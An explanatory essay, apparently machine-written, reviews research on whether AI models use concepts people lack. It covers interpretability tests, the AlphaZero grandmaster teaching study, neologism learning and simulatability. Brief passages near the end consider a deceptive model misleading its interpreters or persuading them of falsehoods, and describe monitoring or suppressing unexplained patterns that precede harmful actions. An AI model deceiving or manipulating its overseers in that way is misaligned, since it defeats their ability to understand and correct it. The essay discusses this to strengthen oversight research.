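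An activation with 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each has *N* = 2^64,000 possible states. Listing which states have a given property takes one bit per state, and fewer than one in a thousand properties have a description more than ten bits shorter than that list. Nobody could store or read a description that long. A trained model's own distinctions are rare exceptions, because anything the model computes can be described by its weights. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, that description takes about 16 gigabytes.

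*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the shortest explanation that is right about a model in every case is as long as the shortest program that computes the same outputs, so any shorter explanation must contain some error. This doesn't show that the explanation needs unfamiliar concepts, since a long text such as a phone book can contain none. It also doesn't rule out a much shorter explanation that is wrong only in cases nobody cares about.

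To show that a model uses a distinction people have no concept for, researchers would need evidence about a particular pattern in that model. They would have to show that the pattern is stable, that the model uses it, and that no reasonably short combination of human concepts could capture it. Counting arguments don't establish any of these things.

### Pointing to a pattern and saying what it means

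Researchers can point to a pattern by giving its coordinates or a procedure that detects it. To interpret the pattern, they have to say, in terms people understand, what distinction it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues call the first task designation and expect it to sometimes succeed where interpretation fails.

Medicine has a mild example. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that clinicians trained on 84,743 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which 93% of the time. The clinicians knew of no retinal feature that would let them do the same. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, networks also distinguished men from women among patients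 with an eye disease, although earlier tests suggested that ophthalmologists can't do this better than chance.

The researchers supplied the labels "male" and "female", which are familiar concepts, but people have no concept for whatever the network detects in the image. On photographs from another clinic, the first network's accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% when there was disease in the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp vision. The fovea seems to matter, but a doctor still wouldn't know from this what to look for there.

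Even a well-chosen example may not settle what a pattern means. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) compares engineers to a linguist imagined by the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, an image classifier learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

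Demichelis concludes that people can only ever partially interpret such systems. But engineers have an advantage over Quine's linguist, because they can remove the snow from the picture and see whether the classifier still labels it "wolf". Quine's problem also arises for rabbits, which everyone has a concept for, so it gives no special reason to think that models use distinctions people have no concept for.

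A familiar label can also hide how a model's concept differs from the human one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a well-known neuron whose activation matched human ratings of sentiment fairly well. They suggest giving such a concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out. They add that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

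### How to test a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose finding a pattern in the model first and interpreting it last, whereas most searches start with a human concept and look for a matching pattern. One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a piece of music that sets up an ending and then avoids it, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a program's result. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly fits all four, but the model might be using a more precise distinction.

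Researchers would first check that the pattern recurs across prompts and datasets, preferably using more than one method. They would then intervene on it. If *Z* is the strength of the pattern and *Y* is something measurable about the output, the pattern has an effect when

*P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))*

Here *do* means the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They can also replace the pattern with a reference value, but they have to justify that value, because zero doesn't always mean the pattern is absent.

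A strong enough push in any direction will disturb a network, so the researchers compare the effect with that of equally strong pushes in random directions and check that the output is still fluent. They also have to repeat the experiment on new data, with the procedure fixed in advance, because anyone who searches through thousands of patterns and outcomes will find a striking match between the two by chance.

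To weigh the results, Pierucci and colleagues suggest a Bayes factor:

*Bayes factor = P(data | the pattern has its own effect) / P(data | only general disturbance)*

Suppose an outcome would occur in 30% of runs if the pattern has an effect of its own, and in 10% if it only causes general disturbance. If the outcome occurs in 6 of 20 runs, the Bayes factor is (0.3/0.1)⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴, so the data are about 22 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A real analysis would average over a range of possible rates instead of assuming these two.

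The researchers would only then try to describe the pattern. If their descriptions remain weak or keep changing while the pattern behaves consistently, it becomes a serious candidate for a distinction that people have no concept for.

The earlier experiments are standard and could be convincing. The last step is much harder to trust because it treats a failure to find a description as evidence that people lack the concept. Anthropic's neuron for citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text might pass every earlier check and have no good single label, yet people could describe it by listing those four familiar concepts. The interpreter model may also have stopped too soon, as happened with features that became explainable after repeated experiments.

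An experiment with invented words shows how easily the last step could mislead. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word. They trained one word to mean an answer that overuses "like". "Like" made up 9% of the words in the training examples, compared with 0.3% in the model's normal answers, and the new word produced the same increase in the model's answers.

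The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant and replaced the words in the prompt with its descriptions. On average across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap between normal answers and the training examples, and Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83%. For the "like" word, though, the description closed only 32%, and the best one-word synonym closed 5%. By the standard of the proposed test, the word had a strong, stable effect and a weak description, even though any reader can understand "uses the word 'like' too often".

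A stricter test would include patterns whose meaning researchers already know, to measure how often the describing method misses a simple description. It would also check whether a hard-to-describe pattern splits into easily described parts, and whether descriptions keep improving with better interpreter models or greater length.

### No confirmed example so far

No one has confirmed a member of X. All the candidates in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical, and some would not qualify even if someone found them. One of these is a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share a letter. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that people could describe it completely, so by their own definition it would belong in H, even though it is strange.

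Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If *a* and *b* are the model's lists of activations for the two, their exact midpoint is (*a* + *b*)/2, although people have no idea what it would mean. Any two lists of numbers of the same length have a midpoint, so, as they accept, this one is of interest only if the model uses it, and nobody has shown that it does.

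The nearest thing to a real case may be another invented word that Gemma learned, which made it answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked for synonyms, Gemma's suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had seemed wrong. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never learned the invented word.

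Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The models make the same link between a word and a behaviour, but people don't make that link. People already know the distinction between short and long answers, so "lack" is an unfamiliar name for a human concept.

### Reasons to expect overlap

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them on human instructions and preferences. Human categories are among the most useful patterns in that material, so a model should learn many of them. Pierucci and colleagues agree that a model's categories should largely overlap with people's, but see no reason for the overlap to be complete, because training rewards good predictions whether or not people can understand the steps behind them.

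The overlap between a model's concepts and people's may also shrink when training rewards something other than imitating human language. In one experiment, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for success at a shared task. Extra training on grammar and meaning could limit the drift. Other networks never learn from text. An electronic nose, for example, represents a smell as the changing response of a set of gas sensors, and people have few words for the differences it records.

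People can also build new concepts from old ones. Nobody has met a centaur, but anyone who knows what people and horses are can understand the word. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can understand the difference without having such words. A concept that seems to lie outside H may therefore need only a good explanation. These examples are a strong reason to doubt that a missing word means a missing concept, but they don't show that every distinction is a manageable combination of familiar ones.

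Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves, partly because models still react to changes in a prompt that mean nothing to people. They also expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks. But being better at a task doesn't always require new concepts, since a program can beat a person at arithmetic by using the same concepts faster.

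### What separately trained models share

If models trained in different ways end up with similar representations, they may be picking up structure in the world, which people could have picked up too. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with 1,024 images and matching texts. They gave the images to vision models and the texts to language models, which made 204 pairs of models. One of their measures finds the ten nearest neighbours of each item in both models and counts how many are the same:

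*overlap = average of (shared neighbours / 10)*

Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%, by chance. For other measures, which compare the overall geometry, the chance score rises with the length of the activations. Comparing more layers and reporting the best match raises scores further. Large models could therefore look more alike simply because they are large.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and recorded how high the scores went anyway. They counted only similarity above that level:

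*calibrated score = (score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold)*

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. More capable language models seem to match vision models more closely in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

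*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement isn't limited to close neighbours. The researchers linked all 1,024 items with the shortest possible network of 1,023 connections and compared these connections across the same 204 pairs. This agreement also generally rose with capability. When they also required the distances to match, the scores dropped. Neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its value under a loose requirement but only 5.8% under a much stricter one.

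*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes these studies' different conclusions to their different criteria for agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says researchers have no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) provides more direct evidence that different models have features in common. It translated the activations of four language models into a common format and trained a single sparse autoencoder on the result. This autoencoder, which has 32,768 features, did 93.8% to 98.8% as well as separate autoencoders at preserving the models' predictions. It also explained about 89% of the variance in a fifth model that it was not trained on. Some of this agreement may come from the translation step, which has to fit the models into one format, but such results would be difficult to get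 if the models had little in common.

None of this shows that the shared features are in H. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could share a distinction that people lack. The neighbour tests are also too coarse to detect a rare distinction, since it would hardly change which of 1,024 ordinary items are closest together. Convergence would still make X easier to study. A candidate that appeared in several separately trained models would be less likely to be an accident of one training run, and people who learned the concept could use it to understand more than one model.

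### Finding what the search was for

Pierucci and colleagues dispute that the lack of examples is evidence that X is empty. They compare this lack to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of alien life in such a large universe. Methods for looking inside models mostly search for human concepts. A probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect, and other methods compare texts that researchers have already sorted by some property. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, likewise note that researchers typically match internal patterns to everyday psychological categories such as belief and desire.

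Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers usually judge them by whether people can label the features they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these tools also assume a feature is a direction in the activations that is active only occasionally. They could miss a concept that takes another form.

This weakens the argument from missing examples, but it isn't evidence that X has members. Some searches were also broader. Cammarata's audits, for example, started from neurons rather than from a list of human concepts, and they left few neuron poles unexplained. If X were large and its members had their own neurons, the audits should have left more poles unexplained. But they focused on strong activations, and an auditor who expects a familiar concept may accept one that fits only roughly.

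### Unnamed, slow to learn or impossible to learn

The statement "people have no concept for this" can mean three different things, and *Xeno-Interpretability* uses X for all of them:

| Situation | Possible example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has described the concept yet | Whatever networks detect in the retina | Someone finds a description that works |
| The concept takes years of study | An advanced concept in mathematics, for someone new to the subject | People learn it and can use it on new cases |
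| No person could ever learn it | None known | An argument from the limits of human minds |

The boundary of H therefore depends on who is trying to understand the model and when. A concept that is in X for everyone today can move into H once people learn it, as chess grandmasters have done with some concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program. A concept can also be in H for an expert but not for the official who has to act on the expert's report.

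A failed attempt to teach a concept can't show that it is unlearnable, because a better teacher might succeed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, but it could be long, and they argue that people can't think easily with a concept that takes a paragraph to state each time. By contrast, a short word such as "house" can combine with others to form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

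A concept could still be out of reach if explaining it took too many words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. If the shortest adequate explanation of a concept were longer than that, no one could read it all. A much shorter explanation might also be too difficult if the reader had to keep hundreds of its parts in mind at once. Concepts that no person could learn are therefore conceivable, but there is no evidence that any model uses one.

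### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no such concepts matter, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the system belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have as much time as they need, good explanations, external memory and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the complexity class to later work, so the principle isn't yet precise enough to prove or refute.

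They compare the principle to the result that a general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps human understanding is general in the same way. But a person can imitate a system without understanding it. At one weight per second, someone with pencil and paper could run a model with 8 billion weights in about 250 years per token, and still not know why it produced that token. The comparison therefore supports the principle only if understanding works more like computation than this example suggests.

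The weak form could also be true without being very reassuring. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could refer to the variance explained, but a distinction that accounts for little of the variance can still matter a great deal. People might understand 99% of a model by this measure and miss the part that leads to a harmful action.

If the principle is true, people can eventually learn whatever machines discover. If even its weak form is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers should consider working on something else, and they warn that the world could come to depend on knowledge no human has.

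Pierucci and colleagues suggest that developers could still locate a pattern that nobody understands, measure its effects, watch for it and suppress it. For example, if the pattern had preceded harmful actions, its return could trigger an alarm. But its past effects may be a poor guide to new situations. A developer who doesn't know what a pattern represents can't easily tell when it will start to do something else, or what useful behaviour suppressing it would remove.

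## Teaching people concepts a machine has found

Developers who can locate a pattern in an AI system without understanding it can only watch it or suppress it. They would gain much more if people could learn the concept it represents. Chess is a good place to try teaching such concepts because programs have long played better than any person, and centuries of study have made it fairly clear what people already know about the game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched a chess program for concepts missing from human play and then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

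AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses this output to explore how the game might continue. People had already studied its games for patterns, but they were likely to notice mainly those that fit concepts they already had. Schut and colleagues started from the network's activations instead.

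### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

From any position, the search finds a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line contains more of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in the activations. Let *v* be the direction, *z⁺* the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z⁻* the activation after *t* moves of the worse one. They look for

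*the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + … for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move t*

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Keeping the sum on the left small pushes most entries of *v* to zero, so the concept stays simple.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Along the preferred line they are (1, 2) and then (2, 3), and along the worse line (1, 1) and then (3, 1). The direction (0, 1) gives 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the worse one, so it passes. The direction (1, 0) fails at the second move, where it gives 2 against 3. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to demand some margin.)

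Many directions can separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off a move or two later. When a line seemed good because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, since those are less likely to be basic, so they used positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the other.

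To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and those from grandmasters' games covered 7,857. Layer 23 showed a similar but smaller gap. The raw positions showed no such gap, so the difference did not arise because AlphaZero's games were more varied. This suggests that the network may represent concepts missing from human play, but an extra direction in the activations may not be a concept that anyone could use.

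Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also found that later layers are less familiar. In a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level, they could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. However, the network may have already used the information by those layers and no longer keep it in a readable form.

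### A network as the first pupil

The search produced far more directions than four grandmasters could study, so Schut and colleagues first tried each one on another network. For each direction, they collected chess positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the inequality. The other network was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished program's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

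Any pupil might improve after lessons from a much stronger player, whatever the lessons were about, so the researchers trained a comparison group on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Pupils trained on prototypes of one concept improved much more than the comparison group on new prototypes of that concept, and they also did better on random positions. Brief training on a small set of prototypes taught them as much about the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

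This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further filter then tested whether the remaining ones were new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction out of the main directions in human games, and then out of those in AlphaZero's games:

*novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games*

They kept a concept only if this number was positive no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

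The novelty filter compares games rather than players' knowledge, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters understand well but rarely get the chance to play. I suspect few of the surviving concepts are like that, but the filter can't distinguish them from new ones.

The teachability filter matters more for interpreting the results. It removes any concept a network can't learn quickly from examples, including concepts a person could learn from a good conversation or a year of practice. It may also keep concepts that are easy for a network, which can adjust millions of weights a little at a time, but hard for a person to learn from four puzzles in an afternoon. Any concepts the grandmasters learned therefore came from a small, preselected group, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether some of AlphaZero's other concepts are unlearnable.

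### Four grandmasters

The four players were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The experiment had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept, with no help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
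3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The puzzles were split at random between the first and last phases. Players were not told which concept a puzzle belonged to or given a description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
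| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The middle phase wasn't scored because the players were looking at the answers, but they wrote down their thoughts throughout. They described ideas as "clever" and "something new", but also as "not natural". One player found a solution "hard to spot" even after seeing it.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square, e3. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This detour, which looks pointless, leaves Black's king slightly weaker. Several moves later, that allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that most players learn to avoid. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

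Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small to me, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts count as separate observations. The average would still be well above zero, but the evidence would be weaker than reported. Nearly half of the total gain also came from one player.

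A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The players might have improved because the teaching phase reminded them to look for strange, slow moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players look for such moves anyway. They may be right, but they could have tested this by having a second group study AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. They made this comparison when teaching the concepts to neural networks. Each phase also had only four puzzles per concept, so one easy or hard puzzle could shift a score considerably. Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

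If the players did learn something, it is still hard to say what. Schut and colleagues described the concept behind the bishop puzzle as a plan that exploits the opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of one's own pieces, but that description fits many chess games. They concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept. They also linked the concept's direction to those of familiar concepts, such as control of space, which hints at its meaning but does not define it.

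Examples can apparently teach people a concept that nobody can put into words. That is encouraging for chess, where a player only needs to find the right move. It would help much less if someone were worried about an AI system's motives, because an inspector who had learned a concept this way would still have to explain it to a regulator.

### Go players after 2017

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion, and in the second game it played a move that it calculated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Similar free programs followed. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of human players' moves stayed fairly stable until one of these programs came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within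 a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The same review describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues. Go players who had access to the new programs improved, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not improve significantly. The chess study lacked this comparison. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers presumably also had less time to practise, but it makes it much harder to argue that Go players were improving anyway.

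*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also cites Shin and colleagues' finding that human games from 2018 to 2021 had markedly more innovation in the opening. The quality of moves rose too, and newer moves tended to be better. One explanation is that the programs led players to drop traditional strategies and explore, which improved their decisions.

But a move that is new to human Go may still be copied from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people play the move a program would choose, and suggests that players copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. A player who has memorised the first thirty moves of an opening will look both innovative and accurate. A player who knows why the moves work would do better once an opponent leaves the memorised line, but an average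 over whole games doesn't separate the two kinds of player.

The remaining gap is also enormous. No human player has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale for Go, and AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Part of this gap must come from calculation, which teaching would not transfer, so the gap doesn't measure how many concepts people are missing.

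Players learned all of this from the moves and evaluations that the programs displayed, without anyone looking inside a network, and they could request as many examples as they wanted. This may be the most efficient way to learn a skill with a clear score from a machine, so extracting concepts for such a skill would be worthwhile only if it taught people better. But most of what people want to know about a language model has no such score.

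### A new word for a concept

Language models have an advantage over chess programs as teachers because they can talk. Hewitt and colleagues used this ability in their experiments with invented words, a method called neologism learning. The earlier examples were a word for overusing "like" and a word for answering in one sentence. The researchers used the same procedure for all of their simple concepts.

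The researchers took 700 questions and had a strong model write answers with a chosen property, such as flattery. To each question they added a request like "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new word. The numbers representing the new word were initially copied from an unrelated existing word. Training then adjusted them until the flattering answers became more likely than the model's usual ones.

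Next they put twelve questions about the word to the model, such as what kind of responses it describes. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into a single description. With this description in place of the new word, they measured

*share of gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)*

For example, the model's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples for "short answers" averaged 90. The description closed 110% of this gap, which works out to answers averaging about 20 words.

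| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | First one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Deliberately wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |

The descriptions do well, considering that the training data included no descriptions of any of these words. The synonyms do badly on average, and the ones that work are often not the ones a person would pick. Asking for an "identical" answer closed 57% of the gap for short answers. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made answers more flattering than usual, and asking for a "tiny" one made them wrong more often. But "lengthy", an obvious synonym for "long", closed only 13% of the gap for long answers, and asking for a "detailed" answer made answers slightly shorter.

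The model offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, and "lack" may be a better label than the obvious one. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that asking for a "lack answer" produces a terser tone than asking for a single-sentence answer. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, the model listed the ingredients in one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." The tone came from the training examples, but the researchers' own label did not capture it.

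The 127% figure for wrong answers is suspicious, though. The training examples were intentionally incorrect answers, but the description called for replying with a random word or a string of characters, leaving sentences unfinished, or being unhelpful. A judge will score such replies as wrong more reliably than it would a plausible mistake. So the description passed the test because it produced wrong answers, even though it would give a reader a mistaken idea of what the word had been trained to mean. Putting a description back into the model tests its effect on one score, and different concepts can have the same effect.

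Hewitt and colleagues also tried a property that people have no ready word for: Gemini assigns the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. Showing the model five examples in the prompt produced such answers 28% of the time. A new word, trained together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers, raised this to 67%. For short answers alone, the examples worked better than the word, so new words seem most useful for concepts that are hard to convey in other ways. The experiment shows that people could use the word to ask for such answers, but not that they would understand what they were asking for.

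Two gaps remain before this becomes a way to teach people. The researchers chose the concepts by choosing the training examples, so finding a concept that nobody has thought of still requires another tool. And in all of these tests, a model, not a person, read the descriptions. The blog post adds that nobody yet knows under which conditions models can describe what they have learned, and that describing concepts less closely tied to particular words may be harder.

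### A teacher that keeps track of its pupil

A fixed description has to suit every reader, whereas a human tutor can ask what a pupil already knows, notice confusion and try another example. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should explain themselves as a tutor would. The model would talk with a person, build up a picture of what they know and misunderstand, and use it to decide what to explain next. The person would meanwhile build up a picture of the model.

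They imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero as a chess tutor. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then name the new concept, for example "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answer questions. The grandmasters had no such tutor. They saw AlphaZero's continuations but could not try a different move and see how the program would respond. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement.

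Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether a person has learned a concept by asking them to apply it to new cases. The concept determines a correct answer for each pair of input and model output, and the person's score is how often they give that answer after the conversation. For instance, someone might learn from talking with a model that it rates flowery language highly, and then predict which new responses it will rate highly. This requires a way to obtain the model's verdict on each case. Where there is none, they would measure a later effect, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

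No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be difficult. Each person's replies shape the explanation, and a slight change of wording can redirect the conversation, so two inspectors could end up with different accounts of the same model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which people could share and criticise.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may lack access to the reasons for its own behaviour. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who speaks perfectly but can't state the rules of grammar. They hope a person and the model could work out those reasons together, with the person proposing cases and the model reporting what it would do. This seems plausible for behaviour visible in outputs. I am less sure about reasons, since a model without access to its own may still produce fluent explanations.

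The method depends on a cooperative model, and the paper says it may not suit one that tries to mislead. For auditing hidden goals, it recommends methods that inspect the network directly. The design also creates a risk beyond incompleteness, because a model that can predict exactly what will convince its pupil is well placed to persuade them of something false.

Kim and colleagues sketch one use with a suspect model, called open-model surgery. Researchers would strengthen or switch off parts of the network while asking the model to explain what has changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers control. The idea is appealing, but a contradiction would be hard to interpret, because an honest model with little insight into itself would also contradict the evidence.

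### Predicting what a model will do

The grandmasters' praise and their puzzle scores measure different things, because a player can admire an idea and still be unable to find it in the next game. People can also admire an explanation without being able to use it, so researchers increasingly ask whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model does, which they call simulatability.

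*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. Suppose a model answers that a penguin could not fly across a lake, and explains that penguins are flightless. A person who understands this explanation should be able to predict the model's answer about an ostrich.

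Testing an explanation on a changed input matters because the explanation can reveal the answer to the original question. From "Penguins are flightless", a reader can infer what the model answered about penguins, even if the model never used that fact to reach its answer. If the reader uses the same explanation to predict the model's answer about ostriches, the prediction can be wrong.

Measuring people's predictions also requires a baseline, because people often guess a model's answer correctly without an explanation. The model is usually right, and they know the answer too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses a two-phase forward test with both humans and language models as judges, following earlier work that checked whether people predict better after they see explanations. As in the chess study, people may improve with practice alone, so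 this design works best alongside a group that makes both rounds of predictions without explanations.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and many researchers now use a model in place of the human reader. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the stand-in has the same architecture as the model it has to predict. The score is

*simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them*

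The paper justifies the substitution by citing earlier work, which found that such scores correlate positively with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. A correlation with people's predictions would be stronger support, because the test was meant to avoid relying on what people merely find useful.

A simulator standing in for people can also predict well without relying on the explanation. The full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* states that language-model simulators "can bypass explanations". Suppose a simulator predicts 85 of 100 answers correctly without an explanation and 88 with one, while people go from 55 to 80. The simulator is more accurate than people both times, but the explanation hardly helped it, so the 88 alone doesn't show the explanation's value. Subtracting the baseline corrects for this, but the simulator's gain of 3 points would then make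 an explanation that helped people by 25 points look almost worthless.

The opposite error is also possible. An explanation with an instruction to expect "lack" answers might greatly improve a simulator's predictions but baffle a human reader. Using a model as the reader is reasonable for sorting through thousands of draft explanations, but it can't establish that a person has understood any of them.

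Even with real people, how informative a good score is depends on which cases they had to predict. As with the descriptions of the weekend neuron, the most informative cases are those that a reader with a slightly mistaken idea would get wrong. Finding those cases for an unfamiliar concept requires some understanding of it.

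## Proofs that are checked but not understood

A test of someone's predictions about a model covers only the cases it includes, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, even if no person has read any of it. AI systems now write proofs that are far too long for people to read, and mathematics has become the best-documented case of machine reasoning that people can verify but not follow.

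A proof can establish a theorem without explaining the network that wrote it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that current AI tools are quite opaque about how they solve a problem. This doesn't weaken the proof, because a proof doesn't have to be faithful to the model's computation, as an explanation of the model does. But a proof can still be too long for its readers to understand, have too many interacting parts or use ideas they lack.

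### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. As a small example, the presentation *Lean* defines a number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, someone supplies *k* = 1, and Lean confirms that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If they supply *k* = 2, the right-hand side is 5, so Lean rejects the proof.

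A long proof has a very large number of such steps, and each must follow from the axioms or earlier steps. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks them. Lecture notes from MIT call everything else, including any AI that helps find the proof, "untrusted search". The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so nobody has to know whether it came from an expert, an unreliable amateur or a machine.

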